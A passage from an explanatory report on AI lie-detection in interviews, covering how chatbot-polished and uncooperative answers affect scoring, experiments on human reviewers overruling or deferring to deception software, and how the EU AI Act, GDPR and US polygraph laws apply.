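Polishing can also make a liar's answers look more truthful. Hauch and her co-authors found that truth tellers used more words and more varied words, and a chatbot can easily add both to a false account. If half of the honest people and half of the liars polished their answers, and polished text gave no clue to whether the story was true, the average cue's gap between liars and truth tellers would shrink from 0.26 to about 0.13. That cue alone would then classify about 53% of statements correctly, down from 55%.

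The problem is worse if liars and honest applicants differ in how often they polish their answers with a chatbot. If most liars in the training data had used one and few honest people had, the model would learn to treat chatbot prose as a sign of deception. It would do well in testing, but in use it would flag people who had wanted help with their English. This follows from how the models work, but nobody appears to have measured it in real interviews.

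Liars can also deliberately rewrite their statements to mislead a classifier, so scores deserve less trust when applicants have had time to edit.

### Nonsense, insults and hanging up

Some people don't cooperate with an automated interviewer at all. The studies of the voice agent and the chatbot both recorded forms of this.

| Conduct | Share | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to go on talking to an AI | 5% | Applicants interviewed by the voice agent |
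| Unresponsive, distracted or uninterested | 12% | Applicants interviewed by the voice agent |
| Unresponsive, distracted or uninterested | 7% | Applicants interviewed by a recruiter |
| Irrelevant answers to several questions | 4% (8 of 185) | Students interviewed by the chatbot |
| Irrelevant or low-effort answers to several questions | 11% (11 of 102) | Working adults interviewed by the chatbot |

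The first three rows come from the interviews that had transcripts, and they are estimates because a language model sorted those interviews into types. The chatbot's participants had no job at stake, so they could probably be careless in a way that real applicants can't. Sylvara and colleagues removed these people from their analysis, but an employer would have to decide what to do with them.

Insults are harder to count. Jabarian and Henkel had no category for abuse, so an applicant who swore at the agent could have been classified under refusal, disengagement or "other". People may well be ruder to software than to a recruiter, but these studies don't show how often.

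The software sometimes gives applicants a reason to abuse it. The voice agent had technical failures in 7% of its interviews, more often than applicants refused to speak to it. An applicant who curses after the software drops a third sentence is behaving differently from one who types gibberish from the start, but a system that records only "uncooperative" would treat them alike.

Deception scoring makes the problem of abusive answers worse. An insult would raise a score from the Pennebaker model, which counts negative emotion words, but might lower one from a model trained on RAND's interviews, where anger was associated with honesty. Neither score would be evidence of whether the applicant's work history was true. The software should exclude the abusive passage from scoring and let a person read it.

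### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy in the research is to tell applicants how the AI will assess them. Lakhiwal's third group learned that it would look at facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and would rate qualities such as teamwork and work style. They behaved as authentically as the people who expected a human. Employers have usually withheld this information for fear that applicants would game the criteria, and Lakhiwal acknowledges research that supports this concern. Applicants who know that keywords count can supply them, but those who know nothing guess, and in this study guessing led to more exaggeration. Explaining the criteria also does not disadvantage honest applicants.

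*Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* suggests handling AI-fed answers by letting candidates use AI if the job involves it, and assessing how they break down a problem, check the output and fix mistakes. Allowing AI removes the incentive to hide it. The interviewer then asks about the candidate's decisions. Someone who pasted in an answer may struggle to explain why they rejected an alternative, which a person who did the work can usually do. This approach doesn't help when the employer needs facts about the applicant's past, as in a clearance interview, and a good enough helper can also answer follow-up questions.

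ClearanceJobs recommends tougher measures, including live identity checks, a camera sweep of the room, software that monitors eye movement and sound, and a final interview in person or with a panel. It also tells recruiters to watch for pauses before answers, fixed gazes, lip movements that don't match the speech, and "overly perfect" replies, but warns that a single sign proves nothing.

Most of those signs have innocent causes. A slow connection produces pauses and bad lip-syncing. Applicants who are translating in their heads also pause, and those who prepared thoroughly sound rehearsed. As an invented example, suppose 2% of 1,000 applicants have a hidden helper, and monitoring software catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It would flag 16 cheats and 98 honest people. Any employer who buys such software needs to know the real rates.

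The measures also burden applicants nobody suspects. A room sweep shows a stranger the applicant's home, and perhaps the relatives who share the room. An interview in person can mean a day's lost pay and a train fare. Even an ordinary automated interview puts people off. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four real jobs to an AI interview, and 1,108, about a quarter, completed it. They attribute a similar completion rate in a second experiment to the interview's length of 30 to 40 minutes. Some who dropped out presumably had little interest in the job, but others may have had a shift to work or children to look after, and each extra check gives them another reason to quit.

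An identity check is probably worth doing, since it takes a minute and stops the crudest stand-ins. It has to be repeated later, or the real applicant can log in and then let someone else take over. Checks that take more work make more sense near the end, when the employer has a few finalists and can call their referees, confirm their degrees and ask them in person about what they told the software.

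## What happens when people may overrule the software

A human reviewer improves a lie detector by correcting its wrong verdicts and leaving the right ones alone. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, tested whether people can do this. Their software alone was right 69% of the time. When people could overrule it freely, accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing.

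### A slider set to the software's verdict

The researchers recruited 2,027 people online and asked about their most important activity outside work in the coming week, such as a brother's wedding. Some described their own plans. The others saw three activities that truthful participants had entered, said which ones they would not be doing, and had to pretend that one of those was theirs. The researchers removed very short answers and people who failed a check on the instructions, which left 1,640 statements. These averaged 53 words, about as long as the typed answers in the chatbot job interviews.

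The software used LIWC to sort each statement's words into 93 categories, and a machine-learning algorithm used the results to estimate the probability that the statement was false. The researchers trained the algorithm on 1,313 statements and tested it on the other 327.

Next, 586 people judged 325 of the test statements. Each person read five and rated them on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), earning 25 pence for every correct judgment. One group saw no software verdict, and their slider started at 50. In the other two groups, the slider started at the software's score. People in the "overrule" group could move it anywhere, while those in the "adjust" group could move it by at most 10 points.

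| Who decided | Lies identified | Truths identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 76% | 60% | 69% |
| People alone | 24% | 78% | 50% |
| People who could overrule the software | 25% | 76% | 51% |
| People who could adjust its score by 10 points | 60% | 74% | 67% |

The researchers averaged about three people's ratings of each statement, so the human results describe small panels and not single reviewers.

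### How truth bias cancelled the software's advantage

People who could overrule the software performed almost exactly like people who had never seen its score. The paper's counts show how little the verdicts mattered. The panels kept 101 of the software's 215 correct verdicts and 44 of its 95 wrong ones. A correct verdict therefore survived 47% of the time and a wrong one 46%. (These counts imply an accuracy of 49%, slightly below the 51% reported, but both are at chance level.)

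Most of the changes were toward "truthful", consistent with truth bias. People moved the lies almost twice as far in that direction as the truths. A simple explanation is that the software had given the lies higher scores, so someone who ignored the score and put most statements at the same fairly trusting point on the slider would have to move the lies further. When the slider started at 50 for every statement, people shifted lies and truths equally.

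With reviewers overruling the software, 25% of liars and 24% of honest people would be flagged. An agency could get about the same result by picking a quarter of its applicants at random, with no software and no reviewers. The reviewers' truth bias could still be useful where few people lie, because it means fewer honest people are flagged. If 1% of 10,000 interviewees were lying, the software alone would flag 76 liars and 3,960 honest people. After review, 25 liars and 2,376 honest people would be flagged. Review would therefore spare 1,584 honest people but miss 51 more liars.

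The adjust group preserved most of the software's accuracy because moving a score by 10 points reverses a verdict only if the score was already near the threshold. Even so, its panels corrected 23 errors and reversed 28 correct verdicts. They flagged fewer honest people and missed more liars than the software did, but the adjusted scores separated lies from truths no better than the original ones. Raising the software's threshold would have had much the same effect without paying reviewers.

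Some institutions hope to send reviewers only the cases where the software's prediction is uncertain. In this experiment, human review didn't help with those cases either. On the 101 statements to which the software gave a probability between 45% and 55%, it was right 56% of the time and the people who could overrule it were right 49%. People did better only on the 27 statements with probabilities closest to 50%, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

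### Five pence for a second opinion

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people deferred to the software instead of overruling it. The researchers had 986 people each write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a reader believed the lie. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on the statements that passed a quality check. The fine-tuned model correctly identified 81% of the lies and 53% of the truths, for an accuracy of 67%.

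Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They knew that half the statements were false, that a correct judgment would earn them 50 pence, and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers randomly divided these judges into four groups of 510.

| What the group could see | Accused the writer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 19% | 46% |
| The software's verdict, whether they wanted it or not | 30% | 56% |
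| The verdict, if they paid 5 pence for it | 32% | 51% |
| Nothing, because the researchers refused all requests | 23% | 48% |

In the third group, 31% bought the verdict. When the verdict was that the writer had lied, 85% of the buyers accused the writer. In the group that received the verdict automatically, only 40% followed a verdict of lying, although 87% followed a verdict of "true".

The researchers used the fourth group to check whether people who ask for a lie detector are simply more suspicious. Of those who asked and were refused, 28% accused the writer, compared with 21% of those who did not ask, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who received an answer, 58% made an accusation, so the software's answer evidently mattered more than any earlier wish to accuse someone.

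The Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarizes what appears to be an earlier version of the project. In that version, the rate of false accusations was 18 percentage points higher among people who used the software, and the rate of undetected lies was 36 points lower.

### Why some people ignored the verdict and others obeyed it

Choice explains much of the difference. Suppose the people in the automatic group were of the same two kinds as those who could choose. About 31% would have wanted the verdict and would follow 85% of its accusations. The remaining 69% would ignore it and accuse about 20% of writers, as people without software do. Then

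share who accuse when the software says "lie" = 0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20% ≈ 40%

which is what the researchers observed. This also suggests that paying five pence did not by itself make people more obedient, since the automatic group paid nothing. The researchers caution that a free verdict might attract users who care less about the answer.

On this reading, the two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. Kleinberg and Verschuere showed everyone a score unasked, and people mostly relied on their own judgment, as did most people in the other experiment's automatic group. The heavy deference came from the third of people who chose to consult the software, and they tended to believe that it was better than they were. If an agency lets officers decide when to consult a lie detector, as Spain's police did with VeriPol, the officers who use it may therefore be the ones most likely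 to defer to it.

People were probably also reluctant to accuse because a mistake could deprive an honest writer of money. They may find accusing easier when they can put some of the blame on software. But people who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation were just as likely as others to ask for the software's verdict. Kleinberg and Verschuere describe no penalty for the writers in their experiment, and the judges still believed most of them, so fear of hurting somebody cannot fully explain the reluctance to accuse.

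In real screening, overruling the software may be riskier for the reviewer than deferring to it. An officer who clears a flagged applicant can expect an inquiry if the applicant turns out to be a spy, but one who upholds a false flag may never hear about it. If so, reviewers would have more reason to defer than these volunteers did.

In both experiments, people had only a few sentences about a stranger's plans and nothing to check the software's verdict against. Their only basis for keeping or overruling it in any particular case was whether they trusted the software more than themselves.

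Whether the buyers deferred too much depends on how many people lie. Half of the statements in this test were false, and deferring helped the buyers, who were 58% accurate, compared with 47% for those who didn't buy. If 1% of statements were false, about 98% of this software's accusations would fall on honest people. Reviewers who followed 85% of the accusations would wrongly accuse roughly 3,960 out of 9,900 honest people.

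### Telling reviewers how accurate the software is

Reviewers might make better use of a verdict if they knew how often the software was right. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested this with 373 people. Each participant read ten personal accounts of surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines, half of which contained embedded lies, and was told why the writer might have lied, for instance to get more from an insurer. Participants also saw scores from a fictitious AI. The researchers set these scores to be right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others, and told them which accuracy applied.

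People stayed closer to the accurate AI's scores than to the poor AI's. But when the accurate AI's score indicated a lie, they still moved it toward "truthful", and they moved it furthest when the AI was most confident. The researchers measured performance by how often a randomly chosen lie received a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen truth. For the accurate AI, this fell from 90% to 76% after people revised its scores. For the poor AI, it rose from 54% to 57%, which could be chance.

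The scale may partly explain how people reacted to the AI's confidence. A score near the end of a slider can move little except toward the middle, so even someone who ignored the AI would end up furthest from its most confident scores. But that would also apply to confident verdicts of "truthful", and for those the size of people's changes hardly depended on confidence, so something about a confident accusation also seems to have put people off.

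The volunteers had no financial stake in answering correctly, and their accusations harmed nobody. Those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies changed its scores more. Agencies could tell reviewers how poorly people usually detect lies, but the experiment did not test whether that would help. The result is a warning about accurate lie detectors more than about existing ones, because no system for real interviews has demonstrated 89% accuracy.

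In other tasks, confidence tends to have the opposite effect. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that when an AI expressed low confidence, users tended to reject even its accurate suggestions. Advice from other fields on how to present a score therefore doesn't automatically apply to lie detection.

### Automation bias in other decisions

People also accept harsh verdicts more readily in some settings. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes a study in which teachers could correct mistaken grades. They corrected overly generous grades at similar rates whether or not they thought an AI had given them. When a grade was too harsh, believing it came from an AI made them considerably less likely to correct it. Calling someone a liar may feel more serious than giving them a low mark, but that is a guess.

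Training appears to reduce automation bias without necessarily making people good at using AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, while US military cadets at West Point did so in 3.9%. The cadets' background did not seem to make them less reluctant to follow correct advice. The experiment did not cover people who miss a problem because the AI hasn't raised it, which is how a liar cleared by the software gets through screening.

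The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favorably.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work. Where studies did find bias in such experts, the evidence was much weaker. Several of the other studies that found bias used paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

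Professionals in a working institution can defer to software almost completely. Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether an inmate will reoffend, and officials there disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time. About 18% of the inmates it rated high-risk reoffended. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) cite these figures in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* and suspect that the officials did not know how often the program was wrong. The 3.2% covers all risk ratings, so it doesn't show how often officials disagreed with a high-risk rating.

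The way people use a system can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A trial of a few weeks could therefore give a misleading picture of how officers will treat a lie score a year later.

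### Judging before seeing the score

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the software's. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments modeled on RisCanvi. Volunteers read witness statements about a crime and judged whether the defendant was guilty, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong in one case out of three. Half of them saw the AI's assessment before judging, and the rest judged first.

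In the first experiment, 150 people judged three cases each. On the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its assessment gave the correct answer, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answers. At that stage, 43% of them were correct, compared with 34% of those who had seen the assessment from the start, a difference that could be due to chance.

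A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases produced a similar pattern. People who judged first rated defendants as less guilty when the witnesses pointed to innocence and more guilty when the witnesses pointed to guilt. Once the AI's errors appeared, about 30% of each group got all three affected cases right.

Few people adopted the wrong verdict outright. In the first experiment 17% did, but many others chose "medium probability of guilt" even though the witnesses' accounts clearly supported one verdict. An investigator who rejects a lie-detection flag might likewise still record some doubt in the file.

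Judging before seeing the AI's answer may also make people less accurate when the AI is correct. In the first experiment, 63% of people who saw the AI's correct answer first got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. This difference disappeared in the larger experiment.

In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) tested how the timing of algorithmic advice affects lie detection. People watched contestants on the television show *Golden Balls* talk to each other and predicted whether they would cooperate or defect. Algorithms predicted this significantly better than people did. Viewers relied much more on the algorithms' flags when they saw them before the video rather than after it. An agency that wants independent reviewers should therefore show them the score after they have reviewed the interview. This has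 a drawback if the software is more accurate than the reviewers, because they will make less use of its score.

An institution could go further and keep the two judgments apart to the end. The software and a reviewer would each decide without knowing the other's answer, and a second reviewer, also working blind, would settle any disagreement. If reviewers matched Bond and DePaulo's judges and the software matched Kleinberg and Verschuere's, then

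share of liars flagged = 0.76 × 0.47 + 0.76 × 0.53 × 0.47 + 0.24 × 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 60%

By the same calculation, 66% of honest people are correctly cleared. The average accuracy is 63%, below the software's own 68% on this even split. If the reviewers were right 80% of the time, the average would be about 86%, better than the software or a single reviewer. This assumes that everyone's errors are unrelated, which is optimistic if both reviewers use the same records. Independent review keeps the score from swaying a reviewer's judgment, but it helps only if the reviewer knows something that helps distinguish lies from truth.

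A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Loconte and colleagues cite, had similar results. Combining people with AI tended to improve performance on tasks where people were already better than the AI, and to reduce it where the AI was better.

### Time, effort and logged overrides

Reviewers need enough time for each case, but the benefit of extra time is less clear. People in the 2025 lie-detection experiment took an average of 49 seconds to read and judge a statement. Neither that experiment nor Kleinberg and Verschuere's compared people who had more time with those who had less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, calls earlier findings on time pressure ambiguous.

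Extra time helps a reviewer who can telephone a former employer, but is of little use to one who can only reread 53 words. In the example of 10,000 interviewees and software that is 80% accurate, reviewing each of the 2,060 flags for 20 minutes would take about 690 hours. At one minute each, it would take about 34 hours, so a manager under pressure to clear a backlog has a reason to prefer the shorter reviews.

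Logging every override should in theory make reviewers more careful and reveal patterns in the software's errors. Kleinberg and Verschuere, von Schenk and colleagues, and Agudo and colleagues did not ask anyone to justify an override, so their experiments provide no evidence on this remedy. Logging may discourage overrides if only disagreement creates paperwork. In Catalonia, an official who changes RisCanvi's rating needs someone else to validate the change. The annotation experiment suggests that such extra work makes people less likely to correct a machine, which may partly explain why officials so rarely disagree with RisCanvi.

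An agency could require a written reason for upholding a flag as well as for dropping it. It could also record the reviewer's opinion before showing the score, since final decisions alone don't show whether the reviewer agreed with the software or deferred to it.

### What an investigator knows

The strongest objection to these experiments is that their judges lacked an investigator's evidence. A real reviewer may have an application form, employment records and a chance to question the person again. Kleinberg and Verschuere make a similar point. They had hoped that the judges would notice implausible details, such as a visitor to London planning to take the Tube from Stansted Airport, where it does not run. But each person had written about a different private plan, so the judges often could not tell what was plausible.

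The objection correctly identifies what would improve the results. Investigators do not seem to gain much from experience alone. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues cite, experts who judged interview transcripts were 59% accurate and lay people 55%. An experienced officer who reviews only the transcript and the score is therefore in nearly the same position as the volunteers.

To illustrate what records could add, suppose the 80%-accurate software has flagged 80 liars and 1,980 honest people. A reviewer checks each person against records that expose 60% of lies and wrongly contradict 1% of honest people.

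| After the check | Liars | Honest people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the records contradict them | 48 | 20 |
| Flagged, but the records show nothing wrong | 32 | 1,960 |

In the top row, 71% of the people are lying, compared with 4% of the people originally flagged. Nearly all of that increase came from the records. The software reduced the number of checks from 10,000 to 2,060, which is a real saving if the checks are expensive, but the 20 liars it cleared were never checked.

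The 1,992 people in the bottom row are a harder case. They have a suspicious score and a clean record, and 98% of them are honest, so a reviewer who drops the flag will usually be right. Keeping it "just in case" means relying on the software alone, however much evidence is in the file. The quality of the oversight depends on what the institution expects reviewers to do in these cases.

Neither von Schenk and colleagues nor Kleinberg and Verschuere tested reviewers who had outside facts. The closest real-world example is VeriPol's pilot, in which second interviews produced many confessions, but there was no way to tell how well the officers corrected the software's mistakes.

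### Checking the people the software cleared

None of these remedies helps catch a liar whose case no reviewer sees. Agudo and colleagues propose that an outside auditor or committee examine disagreements between people and AI, though they did not test this. When people review only the cases the AI flags, the cases it clears produce no such disagreements, so auditors would have to check a random sample of them.

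The sample would need to be large. In the same example the software clears 7,940 people, 20 of whom are lying. If auditors examine a share f of them, the chance that they miss all 20 is about

(1 − f)²⁰

They would have to examine 14% of the cleared cases, or roughly 1,100 people, to reduce that chance to 5%. That sample would contain about three liars on average, so it could show that lies were getting through but only roughly how many.

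Like reviewers, auditors would need evidence beyond the interviews. Otherwise they would wrongly suspect hundreds of honest people, and the agency might conclude that the software had missed a great many lies. Auditors with records to check could also examine a sample of the flagged cases that reviewers had dropped.

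## What the law requires of lie-detecting interviewers

The European Union's AI Act lets police forces, border agencies and employers use some lie-detecting software if they meet conditions that include human oversight. American federal law has barred most private employers from using lie detectors since 1988, even if a person reviews the results, but it exempts governments. Neither law mentions software that judges honesty from words alone, so whether either law covers such software depends on definitions written mainly for other devices.

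### Which lie detectors the AI Act covers

The AI Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, the organization that uses it. The Act permits the high-risk uses listed in an annex if both parties meet its requirements, but a border agency also needs authority for them under other laws.

| Entry in the annex | Who uses the system | What it covers | Does it cover scoring words alone? |
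|---|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Employers and recruiters | Evaluating job candidates | Yes |
| 6(b) | Police | Polygraphs and similar tools | Unclear |
| 6(c) | Police | Judging the reliability of evidence | Probably, for statements in a criminal investigation |
| 7(a) | Border, visa and asylum authorities | Polygraphs and similar tools | Unclear |
| 7(b) | The same authorities | Assessing the risk that a traveler poses | Yes, if the score feeds a risk flag |
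| 7(c) | The same authorities | Help with examining visa, residence and asylum applications | Yes, if it rates an applicant's story |

The uncertainty comes from the word "similar". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe polygraphs as devices that measure bodily responses, and list voice stress analysis, eye tracking, brain imaging and software that interprets "speech cues" as similar tools. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a Commission web page, gives two examples of border systems that analyze a person's "verbal responses", but both also analyze something else, such as the voice.

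This gap may matter little in practice. The same web page treats software that rates the plausibility of an asylum seeker's account as high-risk under 7(c). For police, the AI Act Service Desk lists systems that assess a witness's credibility from the consistency of their statements. VeriPol scored word patterns in robbery reports rather than consistency, but a similar tool would probably fall under 6(c) even if a court decided it was not a polygraph.

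The guidelines are a draft and not binding. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the Commission.

A system's category also depends on what its provider says it is for. The amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "intended purpose" by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Even if a vendor removed the word "deception" from its brochure, a border system that sent individual travelers to further checks could still fall under 7(b).

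### Adding a reviewer does not remove the duties

A provider's promise that a human will make the final decision doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission gives automation bias as one reason. In one of its recruitment examples, background-check software sorts applicants by risk. Human review is "formally part of the process", but recruiters may exclude applicants with bad scores before anyone opens their files.

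The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, such as transcribing an asylum interview, summarizing it neutrally or highlighting literal differences between two statements. Software loses the exemption if it labels those differences as credibility concerns. Software that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating them using personal data, never qualifies.

The law can therefore require less of software that only conducts interviews than of software that also judges the answers. The voice agent in the Philippine hiring experiment gave recruiters a transcript and no score, so a European version might qualify for the exemption. But it also ended some interviews early when applicants failed a requirement, which looks like filtering candidates.

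### Does plain text escape the ban on reading emotions?

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* reports that the Commission also applies the ban to recruitment. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission reads the ban as covering intentions too. Vrij defines a lie as involving an intention to mislead, so an employer that uses software to look for lies in applicants' faces or voices is at serious risk of breaking the law.

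Software that analyzes only text probably falls outside the Act's rules on emotion recognition. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the Commission reads the ban as limited to biometric data too. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) gives the Commission's example of software that infers emotions from an article's wording and so does not rely on biometric data.

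A court could disagree with the Commission. The Act's definition of biometric data includes data from technical processing of a person's "behavioural characteristics" and, unlike the one in EU data protection law, does not require that the data can identify the person. How often someone writes "I" is arguably a behavioral characteristic. Under the current guidance, though, an employer using a word-count model has the stronger case.

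Small design changes could affect whether the ban applies. Freshfields lists typing patterns among biometric data. ADAM, the typed interviewer from 2012, recorded reply times and how often people pressed backspace. An employer that used such data to infer nervousness or an intention to deceive could fall under the ban, even if the applicant saw only a text box. A voice interviewer that scores only the transcript is in a better legal position than one that also scores pitch.

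The ban does not cover borders or police stations, where the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk. According to the Commission's draft, these biometric systems need a conformity assessment by an outside body, which checks them against the Act's requirements before use. For the other uses in the table, the Act lets providers do this check themselves. A vendor that removes the camera from a border lie detector may therefore avoid the outside check, although nobody has shown that words are better evidence of lying than faces.

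### Security agencies and research projects

The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A European intelligence service could therefore have an avatar conduct clearance interviews and score the answers without meeting any of the Act's requirements. EU data protection law also leaves national security to member states, so applicants would have to rely on national law and human rights law.

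The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. If a firm sold the same software to an intelligence service and a border agency, the border agency's ordinary migration checks would still fall under the Act. An agency can't exclude those checks by citing security, because the high-risk list includes assessments of security risks posed by travelers.

The Act also excludes research done before a product reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A new project like iBorderCtrl could freely develop its lie detector in a laboratory, but it would need to consider the Act before trying the detector on travelers.

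### What Article 14 asks of a human overseer

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

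This wording requires awareness of automation bias, but an officer can be aware of it and still defer to the software. The table shows how a provider might meet parts of the article without giving a reviewer the means to correct a lie score.

| Overseers must be able to… | What a provider might supply | What a reviewer might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Accuracy figures from test interviews | The share of real applicants who lie |
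| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | A chance to judge the interview before seeing the score |
| Interpret the output | A guide to the scores | Evidence about whether this applicant lied |
| Override the output | A button | Time to check records before pressing it |

Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include records and enough time, and a regulator could reject a one-minute review on that basis. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and does not require reviewers to form an opinion before seeing the software's result. It also does not explicitly require them to check a sample of the people the software clears.

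The Act requires two people to confirm some matches made by remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance. It has no equivalent rule for lie detectors. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes providers declare their accuracy figures, but sets no minimum. A regulator could still decide that a lie detector performing near chance does not meet this standard.

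### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

None of these oversight duties is binding yet. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to December 2027.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
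| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems in recruitment, policing and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into products under EU safety law |

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the August 2026 date for the transparency duties has not changed. These duties have exceptions, such as when the interviewer is obviously an AI. An employer could currently use a text-only honesty score without the oversight that Article 14 will require, though data protection law already applies.

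### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires such a decision, or another law authorizes it. With consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police forces.

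Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an organization cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "confirm". Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a vendor's honesty score could count as an automated decision if employers nearly always reject people who score badly. The ruling concerned credit, so it is still unclear how far it applies to lie detection.

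Article 22 helps people the software wrongly flags as liars more than it helps a public worried about liars the software wrongly clears. A rejected applicant has a reason to ask for human intervention, but a liar who passed has none, and no one else can contest the decision under Article 22 because it isn't about them.

### The American ban and its government exemption

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that a worker or job applicant take a lie detector test, and from using the results of one. The few exceptions, such as theft investigations and hiring by some security firms, allow only polygraphs, under strict conditions. An applicant generally can't waive these protections, so a consent box would not help the employer.

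The law counts a device as a lie detector if it is a polygraph, a voice stress analyzer or something similar, "whether mechanical or electrical", and someone uses it, or its results, for "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual".

A chatbot that gives applicants an honesty score seems to meet the second part, but it is unclear whether it meets the first. One could argue that it is a similar electrical device because it does the same job as a voice stress analyzer, but by analyzing words. However, the other named devices measure the body or the voice, and the Labor Department's regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests, "machine-scored or otherwise". An employer would say that its chatbot is such a test.

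The employer's argument is stronger for fixed questions about attitudes to theft, which resemble the paper tests the regulations were written to address, than for software that claims to detect from an applicant's phrasing whether a particular answer is false. No court appears to have decided whether the argument holds for software that scores an applicant's words.

The law exempts federal, state and local governments as employers, so they don't need to argue about the definition. It also lets federal agencies test some contractors' staff for national security reasons. The law's main protections therefore don't apply to the Pentagon's virtual interviewer or Polygraph Next. The law covers only employees and job applicants, so it doesn't protect travelers at a border.

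### The Massachusetts law and the CVS interviews

Massachusetts has a broader law. Its definition includes any device or "written examination" used for the purpose of "purporting to assist in or enable the detection of deception", verifying truthfulness or giving a diagnostic opinion on honesty. A test only has to purport to do this, so it can be illegal even if it does not work. The law also protects people applying to become police officers, which the federal law does not. Its exception for law enforcement applies only to criminal investigations.

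Brendan Baker applied to the pharmacy chain CVS for a supply chain job in January 2021 and took a recorded video interview on software from HireVue. He was not hired. His *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that the interview was an illegal lie detector test. According to the complaint:

1. HireVue recorded applicants answering questions, which could include "What does integrity mean to you?"
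2. It sent the videos to Affectiva, a company whose software analyzes faces and voices for signs of emotion.
3. HireVue combined these results with other data to judge how well the applicant would fit the company.
4. CVS received a numerical score for each applicant.

The complaint relied heavily on HireVue's marketing, including a company blog post that said video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". It did not describe CVS receiving a separate lie score for Baker. None of these allegations went to trial.

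Baker also complained that the application form lacked a notice, required on every job application in Massachusetts, that lie detector tests are unlawful as a condition of employment. CVS asked the court to dismiss only this claim, and Judge Saris refused in February 2024 (*Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, FindLaw). She held that applicants could sue over a missing notice, and that Baker had plausibly alleged harm because the notice would have made him view the interview more critically.

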